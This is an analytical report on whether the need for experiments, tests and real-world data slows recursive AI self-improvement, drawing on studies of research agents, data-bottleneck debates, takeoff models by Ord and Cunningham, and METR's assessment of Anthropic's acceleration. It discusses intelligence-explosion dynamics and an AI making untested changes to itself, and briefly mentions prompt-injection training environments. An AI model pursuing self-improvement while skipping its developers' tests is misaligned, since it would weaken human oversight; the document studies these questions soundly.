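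Reasoning helped here, unlike in Wen and colleagues' study. On a smaller set of pairs, DeepSeek was right 61.3 per cent of the time when it reasoned first and 55.9 per cent when it answered immediately. The report on the data also helped, since accuracy was only 56.7 per cent with the task description and code alone. GPT-5.1 produced the reports by writing programs that measured features of the data, such as how many examples belonged to each category. The predictions therefore still relied on an experiment, though one that needed less computation than the experiment they replaced.

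Choosing the best of several programs was much harder. When DeepSeek ranked five, it put the best one first only 31.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. An AI that adopted its top choice without testing would therefore usually miss the best program.

Zheng and colleagues built an agent that uses the predictions to decide what to test. It writes ten candidate programs, compares them by prediction, then runs only the most promising one. On five scientific tasks, it took a sixth of the time to match the best results of a similar agent that didn't use predictions. It also considered 3.2 times as many programs and finished about 6 per cent ahead on a measure of how many human competitors it beat. Five tasks are too few to show how general the gain is, but the method is sensible because the agent still runs a program before building on it, so a wrong prediction can only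 make it waste a test or miss a good idea.

Even a much better predictor wouldn't remove the need for tests. Suppose a company has 200 candidate changes, of which 20 would help, and a predictor that classifies 80 per cent of both the helpful and the unhelpful changes correctly. It would select 16 helpful changes and 36 unhelpful ones. Testing only those 52 would take about a quarter as many experiments as testing all 200, and would find most of the improvements. But if the company adopted all 52 without testing, more than two-thirds of them would be useless or harmful.

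Predictors also need new results to stay accurate on unfamiliar ideas. All three studies suggest using a predictor as a reward when training an AI to come up with ideas. This could produce better ideas, but it would also reward the AI for ideas that the predictor overrates, and only new experiments would expose those mistakes.

### Agents with experiments to spare

An AI also has to decide which experiments are worth running. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the study of unpublished papers that Salvaggio described. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data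 going into a model for tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude and separate credits for renting chips. The original authors helped to set the budgets, then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

The agents did the engineering well. They found and read earlier research, fixed faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own, but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

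Lack of money for experiments doesn't explain this. Both agents finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent, and neither used all its available computing resources. They ruled out their best ideas too quickly, using small or hand-picked datasets that couldn't settle the question. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other gave up on six approaches in the first 14 hours, then spent the remaining days documenting a negative result. The author who reviewed its paper called its conclusion "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts don't show that no method can work.

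The agents also had plenty of criticism to learn from. Another copy of the model repeatedly reviewed their drafts and never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included many of the objections that the human authors later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a different approach. They could get a fairly accurate judgement that their work was poor, but could not use it to decide what to do next. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get stuck on an early conclusion.

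The production function doesn't capture this problem well, because it treats research labour as a single quantity, $L$. More copies of an agent that abandons good ideas too early increase $L$, but may mainly produce more weak experiments. Part of what experienced researchers contribute is unwritten knowledge of which results to trust and when to start again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out different hypotheses, and began testing one at a larger scale only when little remained. Its experiments were again too small to support its conclusions, though it did find data containing real changes, whereas Claude had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. The budget for the model's own work did run out this time, but a better plan would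 have left enough for a proper test.

This is a small study, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They might have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Some of the lead researchers had already argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and newer models may do better. The agents had to produce a paper, so they couldn't report that they had failed. Much of improving AI may not need this kind of open-ended research, if raising the score on a well-defined test is enough.

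METR's NanoGPT trials involved that sort of test, and cheaper experiments probably wouldn't have helped much there either. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements to the training program, but their progress soon slowed. METR estimated that the best agents were better value than human programmers only for budgets up to about $3,000. For comparison, a further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR thought cheaper experiments were unlikely to raise the agents' maximum speed-up. If later agents keep finding good ideas for longer, they will have more experiments worth paying for, and the price of compute will limit them more.

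## Which improvements need data from outside the laboratory?

Improving an AI at AI research mostly takes computational experiments, but making it good at medicine, manufacturing or management usually takes outside data as well. Its developers might need to know how an experienced engineer traces a fault on a production line, or whether a patient is still well a year after treatment.

Suppose an AI proposes two changes to itself. One is a new way of adjusting weights during training, which its developers can test by training models with the old method and the new one. The other should make it better at deciding which hospital patients can safely go home. The developers can compare its decisions with old records, but these show only what happened to the patients whom doctors sent home, not how those who stayed would have done if they had left sooner. To find out, a hospital would have to follow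 some of the AI's decisions and see which patients came back.

### Learning how to learn

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports a 2026 dispute about how much the need for outside data would slow recursive self-improvement. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, expects AI to automate AI research first, then use that ability to find a much more sample-efficient learning algorithm, meaning one that needs much less data to become good at something. The AI would develop the algorithm with simulated environments and synthetic (AI-generated) data. It would then need only a little outside data to check that the algorithm works elsewhere.

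Davidson's full argument, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), relies on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, but people now use it to study string theory.

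Developers could therefore look for an algorithm that learns coding and maths from few examples, then test whether it also learns a computer game, specialised accounting software and an awkward government IT system. Once an algorithm passed these tests, it would need no more examples of each job than a person needs. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the AI would have 300 years of experience to learn from. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the rapid phase of software research.

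Davidson accepts that data shortages would slow that rapid phase. Today's models understand today's training methods partly because people have written millions of explanations and examples, and no such material would exist for methods newly invented by an AI. Companies also improve their training data by hiring experts, which stops working once the AI is better than the experts. He expects these problems to lengthen each round of improvement by a similar proportion, so later rounds could still be faster than earlier ones, and he would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the phase. His view is plausible for delays that an AI can shorten by writing its own explanations, but not for a round that needs four months of new recordings, because those take four months however capable the AI is.

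### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, thinks the shortage of data would slow AI down before it had mastered AI research. Research takes judgement about which experiments to run, and large AI projects depend on people who can run huge computing clusters and manufacture chips. Much of what these people know is tacit, meaning they can use it but haven't put it into words. Davidson partly agrees. He thinks missing data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, since few records show good research judgement in action.

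Reed gave Transformer the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. He suspects that if every employee wore a camera, described their work and answered the AI's questions, developers would first need months of recordings, and their first attempt to use them would fail. He also suspects that many small delays of this kind could add several years to a takeoff.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) explains why coding has been an exception. The text of a program is the work itself, so public code shows a model how to do the job. For most other jobs, the internet contains advice and descriptions but no record of the steps, and greater sample efficiency can't help a model learn from data that don't exist. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

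That is a good argument against relying on existing data, but Davidson's plan includes collecting new data. The disagreement is largely about how long that would take and what the recordings would contain. Four months of recordings from 1,000 managers add up to more than 300 years, but none would follow a decision for longer than four months, so the AI would see the beginnings of some projects and the ends of others. *Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* raises a similar problem for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The forecast depends on an AI that can work reliably on projects lasting months, and there may not be enough suitable data to train one.

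Old emails, accounts and project files could fill some of these gaps if companies agreed to share them, but AI suppliers now win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson suggests exclusive deals, in which an AI learns from a company's data and works only for that company. This would protect the company's advantage over its competitors, but the AI would learn more slowly than it would with data from many firms.

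Reed also argues that some data can't exist until people use a product. Nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for something new until somebody offers it, and a simulation can't copy choices they haven't made. This version of the information claim seems right about exact answers, but a simulation based on past purchases could still predict many new purchases. It would probably do worst with products unlike anything sold before, which are the ones a company would most want predictions about.

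Experts can also be scarce. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds simulated environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Designing the tasks takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and McIntyre told Transformer that only a limited number are available to hire. He thinks rushing with current methods would produce poor environments. He knows this work well, but he also has a commercial interest in it. A stronger AI might be able to design the attacks itself, because a program can often check whether an attack succeeded. Checking whether a simulated business negotiation is realistic would be harder.

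### How much less data do people need?

People are the main evidence that a much more sample-efficient algorithm is possible. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 100,000 to a million times as much.

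Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks that data have driven most of the recent progress. Companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking guides. Models need these examples partly because reinforcement learning can only strengthen an answer that the model already gives some of the time. If Patel is right, progress so far is weak evidence of how quickly an AI could find a better learning algorithm. Davidson accepts that better data may account for much of what researchers have measured as better algorithms.

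One objection to Patel's comparison is that evolution had already trained the human brain. He replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained brain, since it takes up about three gigabytes and the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution may instead have found good settings for learning. This supports Davidson's view that a fairly short description of an efficient learner can exist, but it doesn't show how many trials an AI would need to find one.

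Another objection is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including this sensory data would bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which narrows the gap a lot. But people born blind or deaf are generally just as intelligent, so most of that data can't be essential.

Larger models also learn more from the same data, but scaling up today's models wouldn't close the gap. DeepMind's Chinchilla study fitted a formula for a language model's error:

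$$\text{error} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the amount of training data. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other letters are constants. If a developer divides a fixed amount of compute between model size and data in the best way, the size term equals $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of $1 + \beta/\alpha$ without raising the error. The amount of data needed would then fall by a factor of:

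$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 8.5$$

This calculation uses the study's estimates of about 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$. Patel rounds the result to ten. Even an infinitely large model of this kind would need thousands of times as much text as a person does, so learning from as little text as people do would require a different way of learning.

### Twenty hours of driving practice

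A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which is a popular example of human sample efficiency. But the teenager has already had sixteen years of waking life, or about 93,000 hours, to learn how objects move, what road signs mean and how other people tend to behave. Patel includes those hours and still estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. He doesn't give the companies' totals. A thousand times as much would be 93 million hours, or about 2.8 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. The companies may also have used more data than they needed.

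The comparison is also flawed because learning to drive is different from proving that a driver is safe. A teenager passes a short test, and society accepts that new drivers have more crashes. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate. A self-driving system would have to cover about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before its makers could be 95 per cent confident that it was at least as safe. A thousand cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take three years to cover that distance.

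Minor crashes are more common, so they would provide evidence sooner, and a larger fleet would cover the distance faster. But a more sample-efficient algorithm wouldn't reduce the 300 million miles, because it reduces only the data an AI needs to learn a skill. The data needed to verify the skill depend on how rare the failures are and how certain people want to be.

### From simulation to reality

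Reed doubts that an AI in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. Davidson replies that AI companies would have some real tasks, so they could check and revise. A few tasks might be enough to expose a bad algorithm, but it is harder to say how many would show that an algorithm is good. If an algorithm learned all 20 tasks in a random sample of unfamiliar digital tasks, the developers could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on less than about 14 per cent of such tasks. This result wouldn't cover tasks in factories or hospitals, because the sample didn't include any.

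In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical that a single algorithm could learn efficiently for every task. They point out that language models can already learn some things from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that useful ability comes from repeated use in the world. A company releases a product, learns from its failures, improves it and can then use it in more situations. AlphaZero completed a similar loop in hours because it could play against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely add far more cars after each improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many industries, and sometimes individual organisations, to need their own loops because much of their knowledge is tacit or private. But these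 loops can run at the same time. If a thousand hospitals each needed a year to adapt an AI, adapting it for all of them would cost more than for one but wouldn't have to take longer.

They also describe a tool that Epic, an American health-records company, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test data partly gave away the answer. Use in hospitals revealed how badly the tool performed, though a careful reader of the input list could have noticed this fault beforehand. People can find faults in a test by reasoning, but it is hard to know when they have found all of them.

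Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, so they don't need to deny that AI could speed up software research. They disagree with Davidson about how soon the results of that research would make AI capable in the rest of the economy.

### Learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect learning from the world to take AI well beyond human ability. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped to found the field of reinforcement learning. They object to training in which an expert judges an AI's answer before anyone has tried it, because the AI then can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens in the world. A health assistant might learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor from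 exam results.

Without contact with reality, Silver and Sutton argue, an AI would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". An AI trained only on the thinking of 300 years ago might have explained everything with Newton's mechanics, and scientists needed experiments to get further. The argument is strong for physics but goes too far as a claim about all knowledge. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton count this as experience too, but AlphaProof learned new mathematics without any outside data in the narrower sense.

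A measured result can also be the wrong target. A language tutor rewarded for exam results might teach exam technique and neglect conversation. Silver and Sutton propose adjusting the reward based on users' reports of whether they are satisfied, which would help with faults that users notice.

They add that a new drug still needs trials that can't finish overnight, and that this may be "a natural brake" on self-improvement. The brake would apply to abilities that depend on physical experience, but an AI could keep improving its training code during a trial.

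### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, discussed what would slow down a very intelligent AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He listed five limits on what it could do:

| Limit | Example | What greater intelligence could change |
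|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Find tests on cells that replace some animal studies |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the results to choose between theories | Help to build a larger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems | Predict only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials | Improve the trial system |
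| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first, and greater intelligence to make many of them avoidable later. One reason for his optimism is CRISPR, a gene-editing method based on a bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about that system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Better thinking might have shortened that delay considerably.

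Dario Amodei guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others. A reader in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these limits are unavoidable. That is a fair reason to be uncertain about the exact figure, but somebody would still have to find each workaround and show that it worked.

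### How long would a drug test take?

Suppose a proposed change is expected to make an AI better at designing drugs for a slowly progressing disease. Its developers will accept the change only if a drug designed by the new version helps patients. Amodei estimates that experiments on cells take days or weeks, animal studies months, and human trials often years. The figures below are invented but fit those ranges. They assume five rounds of design, each based on the results of the last, with a two-week wait for cell results in each round.

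| Step | Today (weeks) | With fast AI and robots (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Design the compounds | 20 | 1 |
| Make them and prepare the cells | 10 | 2 |
| Wait for the cells to respond | 10 | 10 |
| Animal study | 26 | 26 |
| Find patients | 40 | 10 |
| Follow each patient for a year | 52 | 52 |
| Analyse the results and get approval | 30 | 4 |
| Total | 188 | 105 |

Designing the compounds 20 times faster saves 19 weeks, which on its own makes the whole process only about 1.1 times as fast. Faster preparation, recruitment, analysis and approval bring that to 1.8 times. If every step except the waiting took no time, the process would still take 88 weeks.

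Testing more compounds at once could produce a better drug, but it wouldn't make the cells respond sooner, and it can't fully replace rounds that depend on one another. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes GALILEO, a system that designs peptides (short chains of amino acids) as possible treatments. Robots make the peptides and laboratories test them. Over five rounds, the measurements changed the system's confidence in different biological targets, its choice of tests and its design of the next peptides. The fifth round couldn't have run alongside the first because its designs depended on the earlier results.

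If better reasoning cut the number of rounds from five to two, the total would fall from 105 weeks to about 97. A reliable early sign of the outcome would save more time. If a blood test after 12 weeks predicted how patients would be after a year, the total would fall to about 57 weeks. But to know that the test was reliable, researchers would need records of patients someone had already followed for a year.

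Extra patients shorten some trials but not others. Suppose a vaccine trial needs 150 infections in its unvaccinated group, and one person in 200 catches the disease each month. With 15,000 people in that group, this would take about two months, and with 30,000 about one. Extra patients don't help when the trial has to follow a slow change in each person, such as a side effect that appears after a year. Testing a very effective drug also takes fewer patients, because a large benefit shows up in a small trial. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks about two months would arguably have been enough.

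The developers could test the AI's new version on past trials whose results they had kept out of its training. This would take hours and provide reasonable evidence of how the version would perform on similar drugs. For a new kind of drug, they would have to wait for results from patients. If the AI meanwhile replaced itself every month based on computer tests, the result of a two-year trial would concern a version 24 generations old. The trial would still provide new facts about the drug and the disease, but the developers would have to judge how far its result applied to the current version.

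## How does the need for testing change the speed of takeoff?

If every round of self-improvement includes a test of fixed length, growth can't accelerate without limit, but takeoff can still be very fast. The test adds relatively little to each round while an AI needs months to devise a change, but takes up almost the whole round once the AI can devise one in a day.

### A two-month test

Suppose each version of an AI is twice as capable as the one before and designs its successor in half the time. If the first round takes six months, the second takes three and the third one and a half. All the rounds together fit into 12 months, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never adds up to more than 12. In this model, capability passes every finite level within a year, which mathematicians call a singularity. A real AI would hit some limit first, but the model might describe its growth well until then.

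Now suppose each version must pass a two-month test before it starts work on the next. Round $n$ ends after:

$$t_n = 12\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^n}\right) + 2n \text{ months}$$

The first term is the time spent reasoning, which never exceeds 12 months. The second is the time spent testing, which keeps growing.

| Rounds completed | Capability | Reasoning time in that round | Months, no tests | Months, with tests |
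|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 months | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 8 times | 6 weeks | 10.5 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 32 times | 11 days | 11.6 | 21.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 9 hours | 12.0 | 32.0 |

By the tenth round, the test takes up more than 99 per cent of the time. Capability then doubles about every two months, so it grows about 64-fold each year. There is no longer a singularity, but the AI still becomes about a thousand times as capable in less than three years.

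The test would make a bigger difference to an AI that could already reason quickly. If the first round took one day of reasoning instead of six months, ten rounds would take two days without tests and about 20 months with them.

### Faster, slower and skipped tests

The length of the tests might also change as the AI improves. In each row below, the first test takes two months and the reasoning times are the same as before:

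| Length of later tests | Months for ten rounds | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Always two months | 32 | Capability doubles every two months |
| Half as long each round | 16 | Singularity by month 16 |
| 10 per cent shorter each round | 25 | Singularity by month 32 |
| Half as long each round, but never under half a month | 19 | Capability doubles every half-month |
| 20 per cent longer each round | 64 | Each doubling takes longer than the last |

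An AI could plausibly shorten many computational experiments by writing faster code or by learning more from small models. But these experiments would eventually reach a minimum length, and a test that follows patients for a year can't take less than a year. Tests could also get longer if later gains are smaller, because detecting small gains requires testing on many more tasks.

An AI can also save time by testing less often. If it tests only every fifth version, ten rounds take 16 months, and capability eventually grows 32-fold every two months. But four of every five changes then go untested until the AI has built later changes on top of them. If each change has an 80 per cent chance of being good, there is only a 33 per cent chance that all five are. If reasoning can raise the chance for each change to 99 per cent, the chance that all five are good rises to 95 per cent. So even if testing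 is always necessary eventually, the speed of takeoff depends heavily on how many changes an AI can safely make between tests.

The developers could also let the AI start the next round while the test is running, and discard that round's work if the test fails. This saves time when most changes pass. It helps less when the AI needs the test result to decide what to try next, as in the drug example, where each design depends on earlier measurements.

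### Why generation time matters

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general account of why a minimum generation time rules out a singularity. Many models of takeoff describe an AI's capability, $A$, with an equation such as:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $k$ is a constant and $r$ measures how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. When $r$ is 1, growth is exponential, so capability doubles at regular intervals. When $r$ is above 1, the equation has a singularity, meaning that capability becomes infinite in a finite time. But the equation assumes that improvement is continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. An AI company has to finish a new version before that version can help with research.

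Ord therefore counts separate rounds. Let $T_n$ be the generation time of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ the capability gained in that round. He proves that there is a singularity exactly when both of these conditions hold:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

The first condition means that an unlimited number of rounds fit into a limited time. The second means that the total gain from those rounds has no upper limit. If every round takes at least two months, the first condition fails, because at most six rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are.

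Growth can still be faster than exponential. In the two-month example, capability doubles at a steady rate because each round brings the same proportional gain. If the first round doubled capability, the second quadrupled it and the third multiplied it by eight, growth would accelerate even though every round took two months. The doubling time, which researchers often track, would then shrink towards zero while the generation time stayed the same, so a shrinking doubling time is not evidence that tests are getting shorter.

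Whether growth has a singularity is also a poor guide to how fast it is in practice. Ord compares two systems. In the first, round $n$ takes $1/n$ units of time and multiplies the current capability, $A$, by $2^A$. In the second, round $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ units and adds only $1/n$ to capability. Only the second has a singularity. But if both start with a capability of 1 and the first round takes a month, the first system reaches 2,048 after three rounds and a number with 620 digits after four, in just over two months. The second gains about 7.5 in its first thousand rounds and reaches its singularity more than eight years after the start.

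The result about singularities is therefore only weakly reassuring. Ord similarly says that a constant-factor speedup from AI could make research dangerously fast. If research went ten times as fast, people would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Some improvement loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself, take seconds. A better pretraining method takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of gains if nothing else improves, because each covers only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. The Darwin Gödel Machine may be an example, since it could rewrite its tools but not retrain its language model.

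Ord doesn't say that testing sets the minimum. Training a model and building a chip factory also take time. But the minimum would include any test that developers insist on and can't shorten.

He thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth speeds up.
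3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and growth slows.

Having to test changes would mostly affect the third phase, by making its doublings less frequent. A lack of outside data could also lower the ceiling of the fourth phase. Ord lists missing training data as one possible limit, and he says even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge.

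He suggests that it may be good policy to require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These reports would allow a direct check of the pace claim, particularly if companies also reported how much of each round they spent on testing.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. This is indirect evidence of a new model every month or two. But the training runs may have overlapped, and each model may have done little to help build the next, so the full generation time could be much longer.

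### How strong does the feedback loop need to be?

Short rounds don't produce an explosion if each one achieves less than the last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how strongly progress in AI leads to further progress. They concentrate on algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. They say that better algorithms have made training a model that matches GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, 700 times as fast.

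Their basic model has two feedback loops. In the first, today's algorithms could make better ones easier to find, because good methods suggest others, or harder to find, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. In the second, which they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find still better algorithms.

They measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. This is different from the elasticity of substitution. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which it improves and $C$ the capability of the AI. Progress keeps accelerating without more people or computing power if:

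$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the direct loop. The product is the core loop, which has two links.

Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes further progress 0.4 per cent faster through the direct loop. It also makes the AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of extra capability makes progress 0.8 per cent faster. The total effect is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8 per cent. Because this is below 1 per cent, AI speeds up research but not enough to sustain the acceleration, and algorithms would improve by a smaller percentage each year if nothing else changed. If the AI became more useful, so that each 1 per cent of extra capability made progress 1.4 per cent faster, the total would be 1.1 per cent and progress would keep accelerating.

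Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are to this threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since the first coding agents came out. Compounded over ten points, a 9 per cent gain makes research 2.4 times as productive, while a 15 per cent gain makes it four times as productive.

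Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. If engineers overestimate the help they get, the true figure could be well below 9 per cent. But the evidence suggests that the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their model also challenges Good's conclusion that an AI able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion, because even full automation of AI research might not lead to one if improvements become harder to find. In older industries, from farming to computer chips, the direct loop is far too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. Past studies of software and AI algorithms found the same for progress without the core loop.

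### Where tests enter the model

Cunningham and colleagues discuss five inputs whose shortage could weaken the loop:

- People might remain necessary for parts of research that AI does badly, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing.
- Experiment compute could run short if AI produces more ideas than a company can test.
- Inference compute, the computing power that runs the AI researchers, could limit how much work they do.
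- Data could limit what new models learn.
- Training compute could limit how capable the next model becomes.

Testing needs experiment compute and sometimes data. If either were scarce, a more capable AI would speed up research less, which would weaken the core loop. Whitfill and Wu reach opposite estimates of the effect of scarce experiment compute, which shows how uncertain it is. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence on both sides about the effect of scarce data, including an argument that most better algorithms also get more out of the same data.

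A shortage might also shrink as AI improves. In an extended version of the model, more capable AI increases economic output, which pays for more computing power and data. This would help more with tests that a company can buy than with tests that take a long time regardless of spending.

The model also separates narrow capabilities, such as improving the score on an AI research benchmark, from the broad capabilities that other work requires. Narrow capabilities might accelerate without the broad ones, because researchers can test them on their own computers. That would be consistent with both sides of Davidson and Reed's argument about outside data, which is largely about how soon broad capabilities would follow.

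The continuous model doesn't include a waiting time for each test, so an AI company could pass the 15 per cent threshold and still have to wait two months in every round. Another company might get test results instantly but slow down because it had run out of good ideas. A forecast of takeoff needs to include both the strength of the loop and the length of each round.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

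METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside evidence on how fast such a loop is running at a leading AI company. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) says METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October. In passages quoted by thezvi, METR says it had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys, and documents on autonomous research. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

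METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Several narrower estimates are available:

| Estimate | Times the earlier rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 | thezvi |
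| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Infobae |
| METR, from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express |
| METR, range across different ways of analysing benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Lorica |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 | Lorica |

METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku documentation because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Those unreleased models may also explain why outsiders had seen less acceleration. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could see a jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

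METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though Infobae notes that METR considers this figure very uncertain. If the pace has exactly doubled and the effects of the causes add together, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Lorica adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute may still have been growing at a steady rate. Suppose a company triples its training compute every year, and its models improve twice as fast this year as last year. The growth rate of compute hasn't changed, so it can't explain the acceleration, but without that growth the models might have improved much less. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration without growth in outside inputs, so their estimate that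 the loop is still too weak for this is compatible with METR's doubling. The two studies are not entirely independent, because Cunningham and Whitfill both work at METR.

### Anthropic's own figures

METR's findings matter to Anthropic partly because the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly result from AI automating research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

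Anthropic told investors in the documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The evidence is too imprecise to settle this, since METR's figures fit a true acceleration of either 1.7 or 2.3 times, and only 2.3 would meet the first condition.

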